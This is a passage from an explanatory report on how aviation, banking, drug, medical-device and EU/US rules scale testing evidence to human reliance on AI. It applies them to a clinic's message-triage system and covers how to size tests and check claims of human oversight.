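The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing an alternative for machine learning, which it calls learning assurance. It replaces some of the line-by-line evidence with evidence about the data, the training and the tests. EASA's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, also classifies AI systems by how people and machines divide the work:

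- **Level 1, assistance.** The system gathers or analyses information (1A) or supports a decision (1B), and the person keeps full authority.
- **Level 2, human–AI teaming.** The system also makes decisions and acts on them, either under the person's direction (2A) or with the person supervising and holding only part of the authority (2B).
- **Level 3, advanced automation.** The person steps in only when the system raises an alert (3A), or nobody supervises it at all (3B).

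The evidence required depends on both the AI level and how critical the function is. Even a Level 1 system needs a safety assessment and learning assurance, in proportion to what could go wrong. Level 2 adds requirements on how the person and the system communicate, share an understanding of the situation and hand tasks to each other. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on the subject, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. These also stopped at Level 2, so they set no requirements for the systems that people would rely on most.

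EASA's levels don't separate the clinic's uses well. Message-first and summary-only use both belong at level 1B, because the system supports a decision that the nurse has full authority to make. Yet the forecast over-reliance rate is three times as high for summary-only use as for message-first use. Unchecked use skips the levels in between and belongs at 3B.

### Bank models

Banks use statistical models to approve loans, set prices and estimate losses. In a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7, US regulators told them how to manage the risks of these models. Many descriptions of the field still cite that letter, but the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies, replaced it on 17 April 2026.

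Under the new guidance, the rigour of testing and oversight rises with a model's complexity and its materiality, or importance. Materiality has two parts, exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions. A bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. A model that helps to meet regulatory requirements generally counts as riskier than one that doesn't.

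A bank may need only to record that a model it considers immaterial exists, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. Those conditions work like a usage threshold. A highly material model needs much fuller testing and validation, normally before first use, including a review of its design and a comparison of its outputs with actual outcomes. It also needs what the regulators call effective challenge, from experts who are independent enough to criticise the model and have enough standing to get it changed.

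The bank makes these judgements itself. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators describe as novel and rapidly evolving. A bank that used a language model to sort customers' complaints by urgency, as the clinic does with messages, would have to rely on its general governance rules. *Model Risk Management* (2026), an alert from the accounting firm KPMG, reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about such models.

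Exposure only partly measures reliance. Suppose two banks each use the same credit-scoring model on $1 billion of loans. At one, loan officers study each application and often overrule the score, while at the other the score determines the outcome. The banks have the same exposure by portfolio size, but the second relies on the model more.

### Where the schemes differ

| Scheme | What stands for reliance | Who assigns the level | What a higher level adds | Does anyone measure reliance? |
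|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft and ICH M15 | The weight of the model's evidence against other evidence | The company, in discussion with the regulator | Stricter criteria and more detail on data, training and tests | Not when setting the level, though the FDA wants later tests to include any person in the loop |
| ASME V&V 40 | The same | The organisation using the simulation | Whatever its engineers judge necessary | No |
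| DO-178C and DO-330 | Whether engineers verify the tool's output | The manufacturer, from a fixed table, with the aviation authority's agreement | Evidence about the tool's design and code, with more independent checking | No, but records show whether verification took place |
| EASA's AI levels | The system's task and the person's authority | The applicant, from EASA's definitions | More evidence on how the person and the system work together | Not when setting the level |
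| US bank guidance (Federal Reserve) | Exposure and purpose | The bank | Fuller testing and validation, with independent challenge | No, though a bank can measure exposure by portfolio size |

None of these schemes requires anyone to count how often people follow wrong output before setting the level of evidence. Aviation comes closest, because an inspector can ask for review records. But a record shows only that someone carried out the review, not that they would have caught an error.

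They also differ on how much a check should reduce the evidence required. Under DO-178C, full verification removes the need to qualify the tool. Under the FDA's grid, a check lowers influence, but a model that informs a dangerous decision still carries medium risk. Under M15, a check may not reduce the evidence required. The FDA's position seems the best starting point for the clinic, because a nurse who reads every message will catch many but not all of the system's mistakes. Aviation can give more credit for checks because its engineers have to plan and document them and don't have to finish 400 by the end of the day.

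Other proposals give reliance little or no role. *The Evidence Ladder* (2025) sets out five levels of evidence: tests by the developer, validation on past cases, an independent audit, a monitored field trial, and certification with continuing review. The minimum level depends on the stakes of a decision and how easily someone can reverse it. Clinic triage "with clear override paths" needs the audit and a monitored pilot. Message-first and summary-only use would both fall under this requirement, because the nurse can override the system in either case.

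The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) bases the extent of testing on the likelihood and impact of each failure. Evaluators ask which risks the system's safeguards leave uncovered and what would happen if the safeguards failed, but not how often users act on the output. Under either approach, the clinic could stop showing the nurse the original messages without having to run new tests.

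### The clinic under the drug and aviation schemes

A clinic can apply the FDA's draft and DO-330 to its inbox by analogy, though neither governs it. Under the FDA's scheme, consequence is high in all three uses, because a missed heart attack can kill and the consequence rating doesn't depend on how the clinic uses the system, so only influence varies. In message-first use, the nurse's own reading of the message is separate evidence, like the independent measurements of Drug B, so influence is low if the nurse does read the message. In summary-only use, influence is high because almost everything the nurse knows about the message comes from the system. Influence is also high in unchecked use, because the system decides alone, as with Drug A.

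To apply the aviation scheme, the clinic first has to choose a severity. Aviation authorities call a failure hazardous if it could kill or seriously injure a small number of people, and catastrophic if it could kill many. A missed heart attack is therefore hazardous. The clinic then has to determine whether anyone verifies the verdict. The nurse arguably does in message-first use, but nobody does in summary-only or unchecked use. In those two uses, a wrong verdict puts the message in the wrong queue, just as a faulty code generator puts an error into the aircraft's software, so they fall under level 2 in the table above.

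| Use | Influence | Consequence | Model risk (FDA) | Tool qualification (DO-178C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message-first | Low, if the nurse reads each message | High | Medium | None, if the reading counts as verification |
| Summary-only | High | High | High | Level 2 |
| Unchecked | High | High | High | Level 2 |

Both schemes place the boundary between message-first and summary-only use. This agrees with the earlier forecasts, in which most of the reduction in the permitted error rate comes between those two uses.

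The answers in the message-first row depend on its conditions. If the nurse has 18 seconds for each message, they aren't verifying anything in DO-178C's sense, the FDA's low influence rating would be too generous, and message-first use would belong with the other two. Even in the central forecast, the nurse acts on a quarter of the serious errors, so the clinic shouldn't accept the aviation answer that the system needs no evidence of its own.

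The aviation classification is also open to argument. A supplier could describe the system as a detector that might miss an urgent message and whose result lets the clinic skip the nurse's reading. That would put it in the second row of the DO-178C table, at level 4 instead of level 2, where it would need far less evidence. The comparison to a code generator is more accurate because the system's verdict directly determines where the message goes.

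### How a grid can mislead

A grid of influence against consequence rates one kind of decision at a time, so it can overlook harm that builds up across many decisions. Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI system to handle two million requests for repeat prescriptions a year, and nobody checks the results. The system wrongly delays 1% of the requests by a few days. Most patients have tablets to spare, but one delay in 2,000 puts someone in hospital. That adds up to 20,000 delays and ten hospital stays a year. But the chance that any one request leads to a hospital stay is only 1 in 200,000, so a person rating a single request could reasonably call the consequence low.

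The formula for expected harm includes the number of outputs, *N*, but the grid does not. The bank regulators handle this better by including portfolio size in their measures of exposure and wanting banks to assess the combined risk of models that depend on each other or share data, assumptions or methods. The same reasoning applies across organisations. If 1,000 clinics use the same triage system and each stays within its limit of five late patients, up to 5,000 patients could be seen late. No single clinic can see that total, so the supplier or a regulator has to calculate it. A faulty update could also cause the same mistake in every clinic on the same morning.

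Three-step ratings also hide large differences in scale. A symmetrical grid, for example, might give "medium" both to a high-consequence decision with low influence and to a low-consequence decision with high influence. Suppose acting on an error does 1,000 units of harm when consequence is high and 1 unit when it is low, and that people act on 5% of errors when influence is low and on all of them when it is high. The expected harm per error is then 50 units for the first decision and 1 for the second. A step up in consequence should therefore usually count for more than a step up in influence. M15 at least allows for this by letting the more important rating drive the result.

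Spot checks can make an AI's influence look lower than it is. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer measures only a sample of Drug B's vials. Suppose it measures 20 from a batch of 10,000. If a badly set pump has underfilled the whole batch, the sample will reveal it. But if an occasional blockage has underfilled ten vials, the sample has only about a 2% chance of including any of them. The AI's influence is therefore low for faults that affect whole batches but close to total for scattered faults.

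A manager might propose that the nurse read only 20 of the day's 400 messages as a quality check and that the clinic's system handle the rest alone. Even if the nurse caught every mistake in those 20, the clinic would still act on about 95% of the system's errors. The sample would help the clinic estimate the error rate over time, but urgent messages are scattered among the 400, and the one from the man with the heavy arm would probably go unread. A check should lower the influence rating only if it covers each decision before anyone acts on it.

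The other evidence also has to be independent of the model. In summary-only use, the system writes the summary and the nurse's judgement depends on it, so a manager who counted the verdict, the summary and the nurse's judgement as three separate sources could wrongly conclude that the model's influence is moderate. The clinic can test each source by asking whether it would still point to the right answer when the model is wrong. The earlier guess was that the summary mentions the warning sign in only a third of the system's serious errors.

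Even an honest influence rating usually describes how heavily people are expected to rely on the model. M15 defines influence as the "intended weight" of the model's results in the decision. In drug development, where a team of specialists compares reports over several months, the intended weight may be close to the actual weight. At the clinic the two could differ widely, and the FDA's grid depends on the same kind of forecast. The FDA does ask companies to evaluate the human–AI team, not only the model, whenever a person is involved in the decision. If that evaluation shows heavier reliance than the company assumed, the company should raise the influence rating, because it chose its tests to suit the lower one.

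### From a rating to a list of evidence

The clinic can avoid most of these problems by rating consequence before influence. It bases the consequence rating on the worst error the system could plausibly make and counts every message the system will handle. For influence, it starts by assuming full reliance, as before, and lowers the rating only for independent evidence that reaches the nurse before each decision. The formula for expected harm includes the error rate, which the grid leaves out.

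Message-first use is then medium risk, provided the rota gives the nurse enough time. For this use, the clinic might require the supplier's description of the system's data and known weaknesses, results on the clinic's own old messages, and a test with planted errors to confirm that the nurse's over-reliance rate is near 25%. The system would have to make no more than one serious error in 5,000 messages.

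Summary-only use is high risk, so the permitted error rate falls to 1 in 15,000, and the clinic should measure how often the summaries mention the warning sign. It could adopt the banks' practice of effective challenge by appointing a clinician from outside the project who has the authority to stop it. It could also run a monitored pilot, an idea taken from *The Evidence Ladder*. Unchecked use needs the same kinds of evidence, except for the tests of the summaries and the nurse, which no longer apply. The permitted error rate falls further, to 1 in 20,000.

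## Checking a claim that a human will make the real decision

Lighter testing for message-first use is justified only if the nurse reads every message. Lawmakers have to check similar claims when they set lower requirements for software that only advises people. European and American rules each contain a test of whether a person is really deciding, while New York City mostly let employers make that judgment themselves.

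### Material influence under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists uses that it presumes to be high-risk, such as screening job applicants. A system on the list can still escape the high-risk duties under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 6*, the exemption covers a system intended to do any one of four things:

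- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of something a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions.

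The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the exemption narrowly, so a supplier can't obtain it just by adding a human to the process. Sorting school applications by grade level is a narrow procedural task, but scoring or ranking them is not. Giving an official the relevant legal provisions counts as preparation. Recommending an outcome in a particular case goes beyond that, because the Commission regards the recommendation as decisive. Human review has to be "meaningful and comprehensive", and the reviewer must consider what went into the original assessment as well as the system's result. Suppliers also can't qualify by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules that together influence the decision.

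The clinic's system would almost certainly fail this test, however carefully the nurse read the messages. It evaluates individual patients, so it does more than preparatory work, and the Commission counts automated evaluation of a person's health as profiling. Whether the system is on the list is less clear, because the list includes triage of emergency patients, which may not cover a clinic's ordinary inbox. If the system is a medical device that needs outside assessment, it is high-risk by a separate route to which the exemption doesn't apply.

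The exemption depends on the supplier's intended purpose for the system, and suppliers assess for themselves before launch whether they qualify. They must document their reasoning and register the system. Authorities can reclassify the system and fine suppliers who misclassified it to avoid the rules. The European Commission says a disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes high-risk uses. But suppliers don't have to measure how often people follow the output.

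None of the high-risk duties apply yet. Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection* reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The guidelines are not binding. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

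### Whether a clinician can review the advice

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies it. The latest version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued earlier that month. Exempt software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
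2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional (nurses count) without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't "rely primarily" on it.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that suppliers identify the software's inputs, explain in plain language how they developed and tested it, and show what is known and unknown about the individual patient. One of its examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The algorithm was trained on 100,000 cases, but it fails the criterion because clinicians can't see which parts of the patient's record it considered or which variables mattered most. In another example, a tool that ranks treatments for depression discloses its inputs but fails because it doesn't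 provide the full studies behind the ranking or identify those that best match the patient.

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions also fails the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The FDA notes that automation bias also increases when people must act urgently. For example, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events may avoid regulation, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours is a device. Until this year the FDA considered time pressure under the third criterion. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), explain in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that it now belongs under the fourth. The change makes sense, since the main problem with time pressure is that it prevents checking.

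*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical. The FDA says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate, but the National Law Review notes that the agency doesn't explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

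The clinic's system would probably be a device in all three uses. The FDA's examples of devices include software that alerts clinicians to a possible stroke, and deciding whether a man with a heavy arm needs a call within the hour is just as urgent. For less urgent advice, the fourth criterion tests what the software allows clinicians to do, so a product that disclosed everything could pass even if every clinician accepted its recommendations without reading them. The FDA says that some developers may need usability tests to show that they meet the criterion.

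The same difficulty may arise in future rules for medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about these devices (FDA, 2026). The paper's framework considers how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A supplier could make a device look less independent by naming a clinician who approves its output.

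### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on people. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions.

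The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this argument. If only the lender made the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Michalsons, a law firm, reports that the case then went back to Germany for a ruling on whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

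This test comes closer to measuring reliance than the other two because it considers what lenders do with the score. The court relied on the German court's description of lending practice, in which lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). But it gave no figure for "strongly", so a company has to guess how often its staff must depart from a score before they count as making the decision.

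The Commission has proposed amending the underlying provision, and the campaign group EDRi (2026) says the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In June 2026 the Commission and the member states still disagreed substantially about the wider reform, according to Noerr's *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*.

### New York City's hiring law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer's duties depend on its own view of how much it relies on an automated hiring tool. The employer must commission a yearly bias audit of the tool, publish a summary and notify candidates, but only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule conclusions reached in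 other ways.

An employer can formally stay outside this definition by giving equal weight to an AI score, a recruiter's rating and a manager's rating, each out of ten. But if both people give nearly everyone a seven while the AI's scores range from one to ten, the AI's scores effectively determine the ranking.

*Null Compliance*, a 2024 paper by Wright and colleagues, reported that of 391 employers, only 18 had posted an audit on their websites and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law. An employer that posts nothing may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't substantially assist anyone, and outsiders can't see the tool or the reasoning behind that decision.

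The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The law might have worked better if it had required employers to publish their reasons for considering a tool exempt, as the AI Act requires suppliers to document theirs.

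### Five checks on the claim

An assessor can test a claim of light reliance by examining how long people spend on each decision, what information they can see, whether they are free to disagree, how often they do, and whether they catch planted errors. The first four checks can show that the claim is false, but only planted errors provide good evidence that it is true.

**Time per decision.** The assessor compares the time people take with the time the task needs. At 240 words a minute, a 150-word message takes about 38 seconds to read, so a nurse who averages 18 seconds isn't reading every message in full. The average can also hide how quickly most messages are handled, since a nurse who spends ten seconds on each of 380 messages and almost three minutes on each of the other 20 also averages 18. An employer can inflate the figure by making the screen wait before it accepts an answer, or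 by counting time when the nurse is on the phone. Even time spent on the message doesn't guarantee a proper check, as the trial by Qazi and colleagues showed.

**Access to the underlying information.** People can't independently check a verdict if all their information comes from the system that produced it. SCHUFA's lenders, for example, received a score without the details behind it. The assessor should sit at the workstation people use and see what appears before the verdict, what takes extra clicks and how often people make those clicks. A supplier may truthfully say that the full record is always available even if nobody opens it. Logs can overstate how much people read, because software that displays each message automatically may record all of them as opened.

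**Authority and incentive to disagree.** An assessor can learn more from what happens to people who overrule the system than from a policy that gives them the final decision, since almost any policy can include that statement. If accepting a verdict takes one click and rejecting it takes a two-minute note to a doctor, a nurse with doubts about 20 messages a day would need 40 minutes to act on them. Performance targets can also discourage overrides, especially if managers count needless calls but not missed emergencies. The assessor can trace the last few dozen overrides to see whether supervisors reversed them or complained. Interviews help too, but staff may not speak freely if their manager chose the system or is in the room.

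**Observed override rate.** An override rate near zero, like a high agreement score, may only mean that the system is usually right. The direction of the overrides matters more than the rate. According to JD Supra, the German court in the SCHUFA case noted that lenders nearly always refused people with low scores and sometimes refused people with good ones. These lenders did use their own judgement, but rarely in favour of applicants with low scores.

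The clinic could have the same problem. Suppose the system marks 12,000 of the year's 100,000 messages urgent, and the nurse downgrades 4,000 of them as false alarms. Among the 88,000 marked "not urgent", 100 are serious errors, and the nurse upgrades 25 of those. The nurse has missed three-quarters of the serious errors, but a manager who saw only the overall override rate of about 4% might think the nurse was being suitably sceptical. A nurse who caught every serious error and upgraded nothing else would have upgraded 100 of the 88,000, or about 0.1%. A manager who knew that figure could reach it by telling the nurse to upgrade another 75 messages, even if all of them were harmless.

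Testing staff with planted errors measures the over-reliance rate directly, but the test is easy to rig. A supplier can choose obvious errors, warn staff that a test is coming or run it on a quiet morning. The assessor should therefore choose the cases and the timing. Staff can know that tests happen without knowing when.

When the nurse reads only the summary, a test with planted errors can overstate how many errors the nurse will catch. If an assessor takes messages that the system handled correctly and changes only the verdicts, the summaries will usually still mention the warning signs. On the earlier assumptions, a nurse who reads a summary that mentions the sign notices it and overrules the verdict 75% of the time, and so would catch about 30 of 40 planted errors. But in the system's real errors, the summary mentions the sign only a third of the time, so the nurse would catch about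 10 of 40. A fair test uses old messages that the system got wrong, with the summaries it wrote for them. At the miss rate assumed earlier, finding 40 of these would mean searching about 3,200 old urgent messages.

### The nurse who reads only summaries

Suppose the clinic says that its summary-only system is advisory because the nurse makes the final decision. An assessor visits and compares what the clinic reports with what happens there. The figures are invented for this example, but each of the clinic's statements could be true.

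| Check | What the clinic reports | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A nurse spends two hours a day on review | 18 seconds per message, enough for a summary but not for most originals |
| Access | The nurse can open every original message | The nurse opens about 12 of 400 a day |
| Authority | The nurse may overrule any verdict | Each upgrade needs a note to the duty doctor, while accepting takes one click |
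| Overrides | The nurse changed 4,025 verdicts last year | Only 25 of these upgraded a "not urgent" message |
| Planted errors | The nurse caught 30 of 40 | The nurse caught 10 of 40 when the test used the system's own errors and summaries |

The claim of light reliance fails. The access figure alone nearly refutes it, because a nurse who opens 3% of the messages can't be independently checking the other 97%. The nurse isn't to blame, since the clinic didn't provide the time or the screen needed to do better. The clinic should drop the word "advisory" and require the full evidence for use in which the nurse reads only the summary.

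If the clinic wants the lower evidence requirement for message-first use to apply, it has to change the nurse's work. The screen would have to show the original message before the system's verdict, and make upgrading a message as easy as accepting the system's answer. The clinic would also have to schedule more nursing hours, because reading 400 messages of 150 words takes just over four hours a day, not counting calls. The assessor would then need to repeat the planted-error test with these changes in place, because the nurse might still not read carefully even with more time and a better screen.

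## Sizing the tests, and testing people together with the system

Once an assessor knows how the nurse really works, the clinic still has to show that the system's error rate is low enough. The permitted rates are so low that a test of a few hundred messages gives almost no information about whether the system meets them. For example, a system that makes one serious error in 1,000 messages would make none in a 200-message test about 82% of the time.

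### How many clean cases

If the true rate of serious errors is *e*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent messages is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The clinic wants a test that a system exactly at the permitted limit would pass only 5% of the time, so it sets

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≈ 3/*e*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Conversely, *n* messages with no serious error give a 95% upper bound of 3/*n* on the error rate. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they use it to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial.

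The permitted error rate comes from the harm formula, so the number of cases needed rises in proportion to the over-reliance rate. If the clinic raised its limit from five late patients a year to ten, a 5% over-reliance rate would permit errors on 0.2% of messages, and 1,500 cases without an error would be enough.

| Over-reliance rate | Permitted error rate (limit of five a year) | Clean cases needed (limit of five) | Clean cases needed (limit of ten) |
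|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| 25% | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 7,500 |
| 75% | 1 in 15,000 | 45,000 | 22,500 |
| 100% (no human check) | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 |

The clinic receives 60,000 messages in about seven months, and running the system on that many old messages takes little work. Establishing the right answers takes much more. At a minute per message, a clinician would need 1,000 hours for 60,000 messages, compared with 50 hours for 3,000.

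The clinic can reduce this work because only an urgent message can produce a serious error. If 8% of messages are urgent, an ordinary sample of 45,000 messages contains about 3,600 urgent ones, so testing 3,600 urgent messages with no serious errors gives equally strong evidence. But the clinic has to find them without favouring the obvious ones. If it searches for patients who later went to hospital, it will leave out people whose urgent problem was never recorded.

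### What one failure does

If the system makes one serious error during the test, the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. After 45,000 messages with one failure, the clinic can rule out only error rates above about 1 in 9,500, which isn't good enough for summary-only use. It would have needed about 71,000 messages with no more than one failure. For unchecked use, allowing one failure raises the number of messages needed from 60,000 to about 95,000.

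The clinic should decide before it starts how many messages it will test and how many failures it will accept. If it responds to a failure by adding messages until the total reaches 71,000, it gives the system a second chance, and a system exactly at the limit would then pass almost 8% of the time instead of 5%.

A test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. A system with a tenth of the permitted error rate would still fail about a quarter of the time. Allowing up to three failures would let such a system pass 99% of the time, but the test for summary-only use would then need about 116,000 messages. A supplier that is confident in its system might gladly pay for the longer test.

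The 95% is a convention, and a clinic could set the confidence level from the costs of being wrong. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives a rule for this:

τ = 1 / (L × O₀)

Here *L* is how many times worse it is to deploy an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, and *O*₀ is the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. The clean result has to multiply those odds by τ or less. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times worse and the odds start out even, then by the paper's calculation, ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 9,200 clean tests, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 92,000. Both are roughly three times the number given by the rule of three.

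### Dependent and untypical cases

The rule of three assumes that every test message is an independent draw from the messages the system will handle. Suppose the 45,000 test messages come from 9,000 patients who wrote five each. A system that understands one message from a patient will probably understand the next, so the later messages add less information. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of messages per patient and ρ measures how alike the results are for the same patient. With *m* at 5 and ρ at 0.25, the 45,000 messages count as only 22,500 independent ones, and the bound doubles to 1 in 7,500. A supplier that asks a language model to write 45,000 variations on 100 old messages may have little more than 100 independent cases.

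Dependence also matters when the clinic adds a second safeguard. Suppose it buys another AI model to catch the first one's mistakes, and each model handles its own 3,000 test messages without a failure. Each then has an upper bound of 1 failure in 1,000 messages. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a bound from 2020 on how often both will fail together, which doesn't assume that their failures are independent. It depends only on the total number of tests, 6,000, so the pair's bound is 1 in 2,000. Multiplying the two separate bounds to get 1 in a million would assume independence. Running 6,000 messages through the pair without a joint failure would also give a bound of 1 in 2,000.

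A large sample can still be unrepresentative. The drop that Basu and colleagues found when models moved from scripted scenarios to real patient messages is far bigger than any margin in these calculations, and running more scripted cases would not have revealed it. Even a random sample can contain too few messages from a small group to test the system well for that group. If 2% of the clinic's patients write in Spanish, a sample of 45,000 messages includes 900 in Spanish, and finding no errors in those 900 rules out only error rates above 1 in 300. At that rate, and with 75% over-reliance, the 2,000 Spanish messages in a year could produce five late patients, which is the clinic's limit for all its patients combined.

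"No failures" also means only that nobody found any. When a study reports that a drug caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If the clinicians who prepare the clinic's answer key would recognise only 80% of the system's serious errors, 45,000 messages with no serious errors found provide as much evidence as 36,000 would if the clinicians could recognise every one.

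### A margin of error for the nurse

The over-reliance rate also comes from a test, usually a much smaller one. In the earlier example, the nurse followed 30 of 40 wrong verdicts, a measured rate of 75%, but the 95% upper bound is about 86%. Using 86% modestly raises the number of clean cases needed, from 45,000 to about 52,000.

The margin matters much more when the clinic claims that the nurse catches nearly everything. If the nurse follows only 2 of 40 planted errors, the measured rate is 5%, but the upper bound is 15%. The system then needs about 9,000 clean cases instead of 3,000. If the nurse follows 5 of 100, the upper bound falls to about 10% and the requirement to 6,000. Each bound can be wrong 5% of the time, so to be 95% confident in the combined result, the clinic should calculate each bound at 97.5% confidence. That raises the requirement to about 8,300.

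The clinic could avoid this multiplication by testing the nurse and the system together on ordinary messages and counting the errors that get past both. But its limit of five late patients in 100,000 messages is a rate of 1 in 20,000, so however careful the nurse was, it would need 60,000 messages with no such error, which would take 150 working days of live use. Testing the system on 8,300 old messages and the nurse on 100 planted errors is much faster, but the clinic has to assume that the nurse treats planted errors like real ones.

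### What the Oxford study adds

Some developers skip the second half of that test and report only how the system performs alone. The randomised study by Bean and colleagues at Oxford shows how misleading this can be. Doctors wrote its ten scenarios, which included a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly out of breath. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do.

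The drop described earlier, from 94.9% to under 34.5%, was in naming a relevant condition. Choosing what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor, is closer to triage. On average, the models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, according to Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026). People using the models did no better than people using their usual sources.

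These figures show two problems with the 94.9%. It was measured without users, and it measured the wrong task, since models that could nearly always name a relevant condition still recommended the wrong action almost half the time. A clinic that bought a triage system because it was good at diagnosis could therefore get poor triage advice even if the system worked without a nurse.

University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) lists three reasons why the pairing failed:

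- People often didn't know what to tell the model.
- Small changes in a question produced very different answers.
- Answers mixed good and bad advice, which people struggled to tell apart.

The researchers found the incomplete descriptions by reading 30 of the conversations, enough to show that the problem exists but not to measure it precisely. They also saw models give misleading or wrong information.

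Patients describe their symptoms in their messages, so the clinic's nurse doesn't have to describe them to the system, and old messages already reflect what patients tend to leave out. Only the third problem carries over to the clinic, because a summary can combine accurate details with a wrong verdict. The models tested are old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but we would need another test with real users to learn how much that helps.

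### Testing the whole workflow

The Swedish mammography trial of about 106,000 women tested radiologists together with the AI from the start. In the group screened with AI, the software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each woman's images, and it marked suspicious areas. Any complacency it caused in the radiologists would therefore affect the results.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than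 the standard one, and it narrowly passed because the upper end of the interval was 18% higher.

Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The improvement held across age groups and breast densities, and for invasive cancers, but not for in situ cancers, which are still confined to where they began.

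Even this trial had few events. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. If the two groups had had the same number, the confidence interval would have reached roughly a third above the standard rate, and the trial would have missed its target. The first of the trial's three published analyses had a similar limit. According to Sánchez's review, AI-supported reading found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 with standard reading, but even with 80,033 women the difference was not quite statistically significant.

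The result supports the arrangement the researchers tested, in which at least one radiologist reads every image, but it doesn't show that a hospital could let the AI clear images alone. A study of the AI by itself would be more relevant to that question and much quicker, because hospitals already have the images and know which women had cancer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a system on 115,973 cases, about as many as there were women in the Swedish trial. The AI found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, while the first human reader found 7.54. It would also have recalled 6.5% of women for more tests, compared with 5.5% for the reader. But nobody can tell from these figures whether radiologists who saw the AI's extra alarms would act on the right ones.

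### A device that works without a doctor

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to diagnose without a clinician also interpreting the images. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and tells a primary care practice whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. For *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten practices to test the system. The developers froze the software before the trial began.

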